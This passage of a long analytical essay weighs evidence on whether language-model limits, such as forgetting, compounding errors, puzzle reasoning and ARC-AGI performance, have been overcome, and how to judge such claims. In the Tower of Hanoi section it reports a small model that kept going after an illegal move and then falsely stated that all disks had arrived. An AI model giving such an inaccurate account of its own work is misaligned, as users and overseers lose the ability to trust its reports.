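*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting than GRPO, a common RL method. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues that more detailed feedback is not always an advantage and describes limits to using self-distillation in continual training. Shenfeld's method also requires expert answers, which Patel's editors never needed, and a model that can interpret those answers. Shenfeld's results are good evidence that forgetting can be reduced, but they cover only three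 skills, far fewer than a person learns in a career.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, call this loss of plasticity (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, *Nature*, 2024). They gave image networks a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks were about equally hard, and each had 1,200 training pictures. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did little or no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

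The same thing can happen when the task never changes. A simulated ant-like robot improved at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed on every attempt, and most units in its network had stopped responding to almost any input.

The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, scores each unit's usefulness with a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often, the algorithm resets the least useful unit by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. The algorithm doesn't reset that unit again for a while. In one experiment, it replaced a unit in a 512-unit layer about once every 200 updates, and the networks kept their ability to learn, apparently indefinitely.

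Dohare's team tested no language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. They found that weight decay, which language-model developers already use, often prevented much of the plasticity loss. Plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, so Shenfeld's results on three skills can't rule it out.

According to Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with Sutton, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The *Nature* paper doesn't establish this. In its test with a growing set of picture categories, the researchers kept training on the old categories so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. Resetting unused units also wouldn't help the parcel model, because both of its weights are in use. Sutton may have better evidence from later work, but the published experiments address a different problem.

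### A memory that learns from surprise

Google's *Titans* (2025) puts a small network inside the large one and trains it while the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key k_t and a value v_t, and the memory M tries to predict the value from the key. The update has two steps:

S_t = η S_(t−1) − θ × gradient of ‖M_(t−1)(k_t) − v_t‖²

M_t = (1 − α) M_(t−1) + S_t

The gradient measures surprise, because it is large when the prediction is badly wrong. The number θ sets the size of the correction, η sets how much recent surprise carries over, and α sets how quickly old contents fade. Suppose the memory is the single number 8, the key is 1, θ is 0.1, and η and α are zero. A true value of 9 then moves the memory to 8.2, while a true value of 18 moves it to 10.

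The Titans models had 170 to 760 million parameters, and the largest trained on 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, the best two versions averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests. A transformer scored 48.6%, and a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet scored 51.4%. On one test of finding a fact in 16,000 tokens of text, the best version scored 95.2%, while three recurrent models scored zero.

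This is good evidence of a better memory for long inputs, but not of continued learning after deployment. *ATLAS* (2025), a paper on a related design (unrelated to World Labs' Atlas), notes that typically no skill carries over to a new text once the memory is cleared, and prefers the term "test time memorization".

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) ran what seems to be the only independent replication of Titans, a very small one reported in *Titans Revisited*. Google had released no code, so they had to rebuild the system from an ambiguous description. The memory helped, but Titans didn't always beat older models. When they froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new articles, accuracy barely changed over 50 passes and then slowly fell, possibly because the frozen network produced keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their models guessed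 fewer than 6% of hidden words correctly, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

### Parts that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats a transformer as a network whose parts update at only two speeds. Attention takes in every new token, while the feed-forward layers never change after training. The paper's design, Hope, adds blocks that update at speeds in between. For example, one block might update every 512 tokens, another every 4,096 and a third every 32,768. If new text overwrites something in the fast block, a slower one may still hold it and can restore it to the fast block.

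Behrouz's team trained versions of Hope with up to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. The largest averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. Removing the blocks with different speeds lowered Hope's average by only 0.8 points, so most of its lead over the transformer came from other changes. The transformer was still better at recalling details from its input, scoring 67.3% on one test of extracting facts from documents, compared with 41.9% for Hope.

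The more relevant experiments adapted existing Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters so that their feed-forward blocks updated at different speeds. In one, a model was given material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated both into English. An ordinary model with the same extra training lost most of what it had learned. The version of Hope with three extra update speeds did almost as well as the ordinary model had when it was given each language separately.

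That does test forgetting, but with only two languages. No independent team seems to have replicated Hope or tested it at the size of a leading model. Behrouz and colleagues say that forgetting isn't "solved" in general, since a network of limited size has to discard something to make room for new information.

### How much experience a person needs

A model would benefit little from keeping what it learns if it needed thousands of examples to learn anything. By age 13, a child has heard at most about 130 million tokens, and the largest training sets of 2024 were at least 75,000 times as large. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

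The ratio exaggerates the difference, because a language model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages. When developers aim only at language, they need much less text. In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, the best entries trained on 100 million words and outperformed models trained on trillions on the organisers' language tests. (Adding pictures, in later years, didn't help.)

Amodei replies that evolution did part of a child's learning in advance. This is plausible for seeing, moving and perhaps the basics of language. But it doesn't explain how an accountant learns a new program in a week, because software is too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone to use it.

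The fairest comparison is therefore between an adult and a model that has finished pretraining. How quickly such a model learns depends on where it stores what it learns. It can learn quickly from its input, and can start translating Kalamang from study material placed there. Learning by changing its weights usually takes many more examples. Self-distillation is promising partly because it uses what the model learns from its input to guide changes to its weights.

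Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10^23 operations, while the largest training runs will soon use 10^27. If a model learned as efficiently as a person, one such run would be enough for over 3,000 lifetimes of learning. Patel adds that copies of a model could pool what they learn in different jobs. But he expects gradual progress. In December 2025 he told readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

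### What a convincing test would measure

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) comes closest to testing Patel's complaint. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and can reuse what it has learned about the tools, the data and the user's preferences. The model's weights stay frozen, so the exam tests only learning through notes and saved skills. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

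These scores don't show whether the agent learned. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish all five in 24% of tasks and pass 46% of all assignments, almost exactly the published result. The agent could still have learned if the later assignments are harder. To find out, researchers would need to run the same agent with its notes erased after every assignment.

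*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares the scores of agents that work through 100 related tasks in order, updating a collection of skills as they go, with those of agents that do each task separately. Past experience doesn't always help. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), which used older models, agents with a day's experience did better on hard tasks the next day but worse on easy ones. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether agents carry lessons from one machine-learning project to another and lists several other benchmarks of learning across tasks.

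A more convincing test would place two copies of a model and a new hire in the same accounts department for six months. Both copies would get the same work and feedback, but the researchers would erase everything one copy had learned at the end of each day. In the last month, all three would get new kinds of assignments. The difference between the copies' results would measure learning, and the person's progress would show how much learning to expect. The researchers would also retest the copies on unrelated work to check for forgetting, and record what the learning cost.

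No published test seems to do all this. Six months is also long enough for a developer to release a newer model. By the time *Continual Learning Exam* reported its results for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had already released Opus 5.5.

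## How earlier predictions about language models turned out

Both sides of this dispute have made predictions specific enough to check. Yann LeCun made one on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If you push a table, an object sitting on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never going to learn about this".

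GPT-4, released fourteen months later, answered such questions easily, as former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). This test is imperfect, because GPT-4's training data may have included transcripts of the interview, and OpenAI built the model to accept images as well as text. But language models also handle variations that LeCun never mentioned. He wrongly assumed that models can learn a fact from text only if the text states it. If a waiter in a novel wheels in a trolley and pours tea from the pot on top, the text implies that the pot moved with the trolley.

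LeCun objected to text as the source of training data, but not to training models by prediction. In the same interview, he called filling in missing words or video frames "our best shot at the moment".

### Errors that multiply

LeCun gave a more general argument in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time. He argued that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

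| Unrepaired errors per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The arithmetic is correct, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that it assumes a constant error rate and no self-correction. If a model makes a mistake at 0.1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, its success rate over 1,000 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. The formula also gives a reason for optimism. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a short test, but it allows a model to complete tasks ten times as long with the same 50% success rate.

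Sinha's team tested how well models carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

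LeCun's formula underestimated the errors here, because the error rate rose during the task. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning didn't have this problem. LeCun was therefore partly right about models that merely continue a text, but he was wrong that models writing one token at a time are "doomed", since the Qwen3 reasoning models still write that way.

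The team also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, while DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning couldn't add more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. Qwen3-Next, a hybrid, beat larger models that use only standard attention, so architecture may matter here too. Sinha and colleagues warn that doing well at such sums is necessary for long real-world tasks but not sufficient. METR's software tasks are better evidence about real work, and models now finish tasks there that take far more steps than they could complete if their errors went uncorrected, as LeCun assumed.

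### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple concluded in *The Illusion of Thinking* that current methods for building reasoning models may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, or 31 moves for five disks and 255 for eight. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival's agent unless the actor's own agent was also there.

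Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time and the eight-disk puzzle almost never. The models wrote less reasoning as puzzles neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

Critics objected that some of the puzzles were impossible to answer. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, that is enough for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. The river puzzle has no solution when six or more pairs must cross in a boat that holds three, but the first version of the paper counted these cases as failures. Apple's team dropped both groups of puzzles in a revised version.

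They stood by their conclusion because the models also failed well within those limits. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. A constant rate of small errors can produce what looks like a sudden collapse, but it can't fully explain these results. If half of all eight-disk attempts have gone wrong by move 40, the same error rate per move would leave only about 1% correct after all 255 moves. It would also spoil about 40% of five-disk attempts, which Claude almost always got right.

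*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of an uncorrected mistake. A 4-billion-parameter model attempting the seven-disk puzzle made its first illegal move at move 23, continued for 40 more moves, and then falsely stated that all the disks had arrived.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a test in which models wrote a program to print the moves instead of listing the moves themselves. Several models solved the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle this way with very high accuracy. This shows that they could state the method, but it is weak evidence that they could have worked it out, because the program is a textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test reasoning, not the use of tools.

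Later tests support each side on a different puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models easily solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable, but still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) let models make one move at a time and see the new position after each, so they no longer had to write long answers, but their performance still collapsed on puzzles no larger than before.

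Then, in November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, reported solving a 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error. The researchers gave a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, the method and the current position and asked for just the next move. They repeated each request until one answer had appeared sufficiently more often than any other. Making errors easy to correct at each step removed the limit, as the compounding formula would predict, but people had supplied the plan and divided up the work.

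### Chollet's ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, not how many skills it has. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles should help very little. Chollet expected language models to fail because he thought they mostly reapplied patterns from their training data. In June 2024 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "quite a few years", partly by drawing so much attention to language models. The scores fitted his view, with GPT-3 getting 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o getting 5% in 2024.

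That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough". OpenAI had included some of the public ARC puzzles in o3's training. Scaling up the older training method did not bring similar success. GPT-4.5, a much bigger model released two months later without reasoning training, scored about 10%.

Chollet was therefore right that more pretraining wouldn't be enough, and wrong if he meant that no system built on a language model would pass. The change that made the difference was in training, since o3 learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Defenders of scaling can count that as part of the same programme, and critics can count it as the new idea they had asked for. (Small networks trained only on such puzzles have also done surprisingly well, so a high score doesn't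 require a language model.)

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses puzzles in which several rules interact. The best score in the paper that introduced it in May 2025 was 3.0%. The table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 listed a score of 95.0%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test. In September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. Both results date from the same day, so the difference comes from the software around the model. Even the lower score is more than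 60 points above the best score in March.

### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have been wrong as well. LeCun said in his 2022 interview that some people, including researchers at DeepMind, had expected human-level AI to be easier and had changed their minds within five years. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". At the end of 2025, the best model METR had measured completed only half of the software tasks that take people about five hours. Jerry Tworek also wrongly expected AGI in 2025.

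Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months". In October he said this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but that same month Alphabet, Google's parent company, said AI wrote nearly half of its code. These percentages also overstate AI's contribution, since people still decide what to build and check the result even when a model writes most of the lines.

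In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster on their own projects. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards still believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR's follow-up in 2026 suggested that newer tools do save time, but the comparison was unreliable because many programmers didn't want to work without AI.

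The most detailed optimistic forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025. The best published scores that August were about 75%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, although most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

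In the scenario AI 2027, AI can replace human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. The group behind the scenario later graded its own predictions and found that progress was running at 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, reaching this point would take about 35 months, until around March 2028. Although the group was assessing its own work, the result was unfavorable enough to be believable. Kokotajlo had also moved his own median estimate to 2028 before the scenario came out. A forecast that is about 50% too fast is wrong about the date but may still describe the direction better than a forecast that progress will stop.

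Aschenbrenner also forecast AGI as soon as 2027 in the essay where he pointed out LeCun's mistake about the table. That date hasn't passed yet, but Kannegieter (2024) criticised the estimate for resting on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

### Claims that test scores don't settle

Counting failed predictions is an unfair way to compare skeptics of language models with optimists. One success disproves a claim that language models will never do something, but failures can't confirm it because a later model might succeed. A forecast that something will happen by a certain date counts as wrong even if it happens a year later. People also tend to remember the most quotable mistakes.

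Some of the critics' broader claims are still open. LeCun said in 2022 that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving car couldn't learn to drive properly even with millions of hours of simulated practice. Waymo's driverless cars suggest that he was wrong about self-driving cars, but they needed far more practice than a teenager. According to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he added in 2024 that a ten-year-old needs only one attempt to learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher.

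In April 2026 LeCun still called AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", Brown University reported. That is an exaggeration, because a year earlier the robotics company Physical Intelligence had shown robots tidying kitchens they had never seen. The robots used π0.5, a model built on one trained on text and images. But π0.5 also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of robots at work, so the demonstration doesn't refute LeCun's claim about how quickly a child learns.

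Scores on ARC-AGI-2 are no better as evidence about whether models can learn on the job. A model can work out a new rule from a few examples, but in a standard test it retains nothing from one puzzle to use on the next.

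## How to test a claim that a limit has been overcome

A high score alone doesn't show why a system did well. Seven questions can help a reader judge whether a new method has overcome a limit of language models. They are best asked in order, because the resources a result required hardly matter if the apparent gain came from comparison with a badly tuned baseline.

1. Which limit does the claim concern, and does "limit" mean impossible, impractical or missing from current training?
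2. Is the baseline (the older system used for comparison) current and well tuned, with the same data and compute?
3. Does an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system, show that the new part produced the gain?
4. Does the gain hold or grow over several model sizes?
5. Does it extend beyond one kind of task?
6. Does the stated cost include everything?
7. Has an outsider repeated the result on problems that the developers hadn't seen?

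### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its target

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence presented a network with only 27 million parameters that scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe its two small modules. The fast one works for several steps, then the slow one updates once and the fast one starts again. The system feeds its result back in and repeats the process up to 16 times. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, calculates that this gives it an effective depth of 384 layers.

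Wang and colleagues present the model, HRM, as a remedy for the transformer's fixed depth and cite the theorems about TC0. Those theorems concern transformers that answer in one pass, whereas o3-mini-high writes out its reasoning, so beating it doesn't show that HRM has overcome that limit. The relevant comparison is with an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same data and answering directly. That transformer scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on hard Sudokus and mazes, while HRM scored 55% on the Sudokus and 74.5% on the mazes. This is good evidence that repeated passes help a small network learn puzzles from little data.

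The amount of training data is easy to misread in the abstract, which reports "nearly perfect performance" on complex Sudokus and mentions only 1,000 training samples. The model scored 55% when trained on 1,000 Sudokus, and the nearly perfect results came from versions trained on about 3.8 million.

For ARC, HRM trained on 960 tasks, including the worked examples from the 400 puzzles later used to test it. Rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids produced up to 1,000 variants of each task. The training data excluded the answers to the test grids, so this wasn't cheating, but it let HRM adjust its weights to each puzzle, an opportunity the language models in the comparison didn't have.

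### Baselines that nobody tuned

HRM's baseline was also not the strongest available, because OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC six months earlier. Even a current baseline can be too weak if researchers tune only the new method.

Research on optimizers shows how large this effect can be. An optimizer is the rule that turns each calculated correction into a change in the network's weights. Most language-model developers used one called AdamW, and many papers claimed that a replacement made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW, tuned each one separately, and found that training was at most 1.4 times as fast.

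Many of the earlier papers copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen's team made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate. A paper that kept the old learning rate could therefore have reported a twofold gain for an optimizer that was no better than well-tuned AdamW.

Two methods may need different settings, so using identical settings for both doesn't make a comparison fair. The Lion optimizer, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW needed about 0.1. Software faults can also distort tuning. Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate when they compared it with their own optimizer, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. Rankings can also change late in training, when developers reduce the learning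 rate, so the method that leads halfway through may not be the better one at the end.

Careful researchers can still disagree. A separate study from the same period found that two other optimizers beat Muon, one of the best in Wen's tests. Wen and colleagues think the results differ mainly because the other team processed much less text before each update.

### Which part of HRM did the work

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, replaced or changed HRM's parts one at a time and tested each version on the public puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports the results.

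| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | About 5 points lower at most |
| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Train only on examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
| Use 30 variants of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

HRM's hierarchy therefore contributed little. The 5-point gap may even overstate its value, because the transformer had no special tuning and used less compute. Feeding the answer back in for refinement mattered far more, mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds of refinement scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both had to answer after one round. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that HRM and a plain recurrent transformer corrected their answers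 step by step, while networks without this repetition didn't improve.

ARC Prize also found that when HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the input grid and an identification number for the puzzle, not the worked examples. It must learn during training which rule belongs to each number, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

Jolicoeur-Martineau then built a simpler version of HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It is a single two-layer network that stores a current answer and a set of internal values. The network updates these values six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the process. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%.

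Her paper, unlike the HRM paper, included an ablation, which used the hard Sudokus. The best version of TRM solved 87.4% of them. It solved 82.4% with two separate networks, as in HRM, and 56.5% when training sent corrections back through only the last steps, also as in HRM. The repetition inside each round may therefore have contributed so little to HRM because HRM's training made poor use of it. An ablation measures what a part contributes to one system, and the same part may contribute more to another.

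TRM still trains on the examples from the evaluation puzzles, and it picks its ARC answers by a vote among 1,000 variants. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the released model in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* because it was unclear how much of its score came from the architecture rather than from extra computation at test time or built-in knowledge of the task.

### Larger models and other tasks

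In Wen's tests, the best optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the gain no longer improved benchmark results, with models trained with Muon averaging 66.98 and those trained with AdamW 67.15. Extrapolating this trend, Wen and colleagues expect Muon to do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But the speed-ups grew when a model of fixed size was trained on more text, so researchers need to vary both model size and data. Olmo Hybrid's tests varied both and suggested a roughly constant gain.

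Doubling TRM's layers and halving the number of repetitions, which kept the amount of computation roughly the same, reduced its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network memorises the 1,000 training puzzles too easily, but says she has no theory to support this. Language models have far more data, so her result doesn't show that their developers should use smaller networks.

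The version of TRM that did best on Sudoku had no attention layers and solved none of the mazes. The version with attention solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. Each score came from a network trained only on that kind of puzzle. This is a much narrower achievement than a language model's, because a language model uses the same weights for puzzles, letters and computer programs.

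### BDH-CQ and the elevenfold saving

The start-up Pathway published a more ambitious model in August 2026. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that it cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model, and that its creators saw it as the start of a "post-transformer" era. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter network that reads a puzzle's worked examples one after another and stores what it learns in a recurrent memory. The network then refines an internal workspace several times and outputs a grid, without writing any reasoning in words.

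It solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles (29.5%), with two attempts at each. Unlike HRM and TRM, it hadn't trained on examples from those puzzles, and its weights stayed fixed during the test. This is an advance on both because it can attempt a new puzzle straight away.

The claim for BDH-CQ is about cost. Its score of 29.5% doesn't show that it can do something language models can't, since o3 had scored far higher in 2024. The OpenAI model in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, also scored higher, at 34.2%. Luna is a general-purpose model, while BDH-CQ was trained on a large collection of ARC-style puzzles. A score of 29.5% also doesn't require a new architecture trained in advance, since ARC Prize credits CompressARC, which starts from scratch on each puzzle, with about 20% to 34%.

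The calculation behind the saving is simple. BDH-CQ needed about 0.85 seconds per puzzle on a chip that costs $3 an hour:

0.85 × $3 / 3,600 ≈ $0.0007

Luna cost $0.04 per puzzle on ARC Prize's list, 57 times the cost the paper reports for BDH-CQ. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, to about $0.008 per puzzle, which lowers the ratio to 11. But another part of the same paper puts BDH-CQ's cost at $0.00265 per puzzle for the same 118 correct answers. If that figure is right, Luna now costs only about three times as much as BDH-CQ.

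Both ratios also compare Pathway's estimated hardware cost with OpenAI's retail price, which presumably covers more than hardware. They leave out the cost of training, which matters if customers want a separate specialized model for every kind of task. ARC Prize's figure of $1.48 per puzzle for HRM does include training, so comparing it with BDH-CQ's $0.0007 would be misleading.

The internal reasoning appears to help. In a model trained with varying amounts of it, raising the effort from low to high increased the score from 21% to 29.5%. However, the main experiments include no transformer trained on the same puzzles, so the architecture's contribution is unknown. Outsiders can't easily run this comparison, because Pathway keeps the network's exact design and part of the training data secret.

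Engdahl and colleagues report results for only one model size. They say early experiments on models with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters show "Transformer-like scaling laws", but give no figures. If they are right, the design's advantage over transformers would be unlikely to increase with model size.

The paper's tests of where BDH-CQ fails are more useful. They used new puzzles, created after training had finished, and varied one source of difficulty at a time. The model almost always sorted up to five coloured bars by length, but with eight bars it succeeded on only 1 of 24 grids. In a repeat with eight bars, it solved none of 24 grids when the examples all had fewer bars, and 13 when one example also had eight. Part of the difficulty was therefore in applying a rule to a longer case than the examples showed. All these tasks resemble ARC puzzles, so the paper provides no evidence yet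 about mathematics or language.

### Who repeated the result, and on what

HRM scored 32% when ARC Prize ran it on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, nine points below its public score. ARC Prize considered this drop large but not alarming, because the two sets may differ in difficulty and a model that had only adapted to the public puzzles might have scored 10% or less. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its original result was therefore genuine, but somewhat overstated its ability.

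The evidence for BDH-CQ is weaker in this respect. The paper describes an "independent" audit that reproduced the 29.5%, but the auditors, from Bielik AI and New York University, are among its authors, and they used the same 400 public puzzles. The audit makes it more believable that the system produces the reported answers, but it doesn't test how well BDH-CQ would do on hidden puzzles.

A model's score also depends on how its attempts are counted. In October 2026, Odyssey announced that its world model, Odyssey-3 Pro, had set a record of 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified. IT之家's *66.1 分登顶* explains that this test gives a model the beginning of a video of a real physics experiment and compares the model's continuation with what happened. According to Inc. Russia, the 66.1 came from a single run in which a selection method chose one of eight generated videos for each task. The benchmark's rules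 require four runs and their standard deviation, which shows how much the score varies by chance. Without selection, Odyssey-3 averaged 63.37 over four runs.

Extra attempts can raise a score a great deal, as the pass@k results for reinforcement learning showed. They raised Odyssey's score by less than three points, so most of that score didn't depend on them. Selecting the best attempt is also legitimate if the method can choose without seeing the real outcome, but a user would have to generate eight videos to get one. A fair comparison would give every competitor the same number of attempts. It would also account for the software used with each model, which can change a score substantially, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores show.

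Odyssey-3 may do better on transfer to other tasks. Inc. Russia reports that a controller trained on about two hours of recordings from the video game GTA V transferred its skills to Red Dead Redemption 2 without further training. However, Odyssey's *Introducing CaliBench*, published two months before the record, argued that the best models were "nowhere near" reproducing the full range of physical outcomes. A model can generate one convincing die roll and still get the odds of each number wrong. IT之家 describes Odyssey-3 as a diffusion transformer, so its success would be stronger evidence for video data and a different training objective than for a new architecture.

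### Claims that a limit is permanent

The same questions apply to pessimistic claims. In May 2026 Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argued in TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* that transformers can't reason under constraints. She relied on tests in which o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 solved none of the hard Sudokus. She concluded that "today's most advanced models can't pass it without workarounds".

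All three models date from early 2025, and the time horizons METR measures had grown many times longer by the time of the article. No one seems to have published results for 2026 models on these Sudokus. Stamirowska could still be right about the 2026 models, but scores from models more than a year old can't establish that.

The Sudoku scores come from the HRM paper, and HRM's two modules are themselves built from transformer layers, which is a bigger problem for her explanation. HRM solved 55% of the puzzles, and the version of TRM with attention solved 74.7%, so transformer layers don't prevent a network from solving Sudoku. How many times the data pass through the layers and how the network is trained matter more. The theorems about fixed depth don't support her explanation either, because they concern inputs that grow without limit and a Sudoku always has 81 squares.

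Stamirowska counts writing a program to solve the Sudoku puzzle as a workaround. That rule is reasonable for a test of unaided reasoning, but users can let a model run code, so the result means something different for them. She replies that many decisions in medicine and law have no rules precise enough to program. That is a fair point, but it also implies that Sudoku, whose rules are completely precise, is a poor test of those decisions.

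To show that a limit is permanent, a critic would need a proof that covers the system people actually use, including the intermediate steps it writes and the tools it uses. Repeated failures can also make it more likely that a limit is permanent, but they need to persist as models get larger and training methods change, because failures in one generation of models are only evidence about that generation.

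### What funding and adoption show

When the tests are inconclusive, people often point to investment instead. Odyssey raised $310 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.45 billion, and its lead investor said it could help define AI "beyond language models", according to Verdict's *AI world model startup Odyssey lands $310m in Series B*. This shows that well-informed people think the idea might work, but not that it probably will, because investors can profit from unlikely bets if the possible return is large enough. Amazon, one of the backers, also gains a cloud customer, since Odyssey chose Amazon Web Services as its preferred provider in the same announcement.

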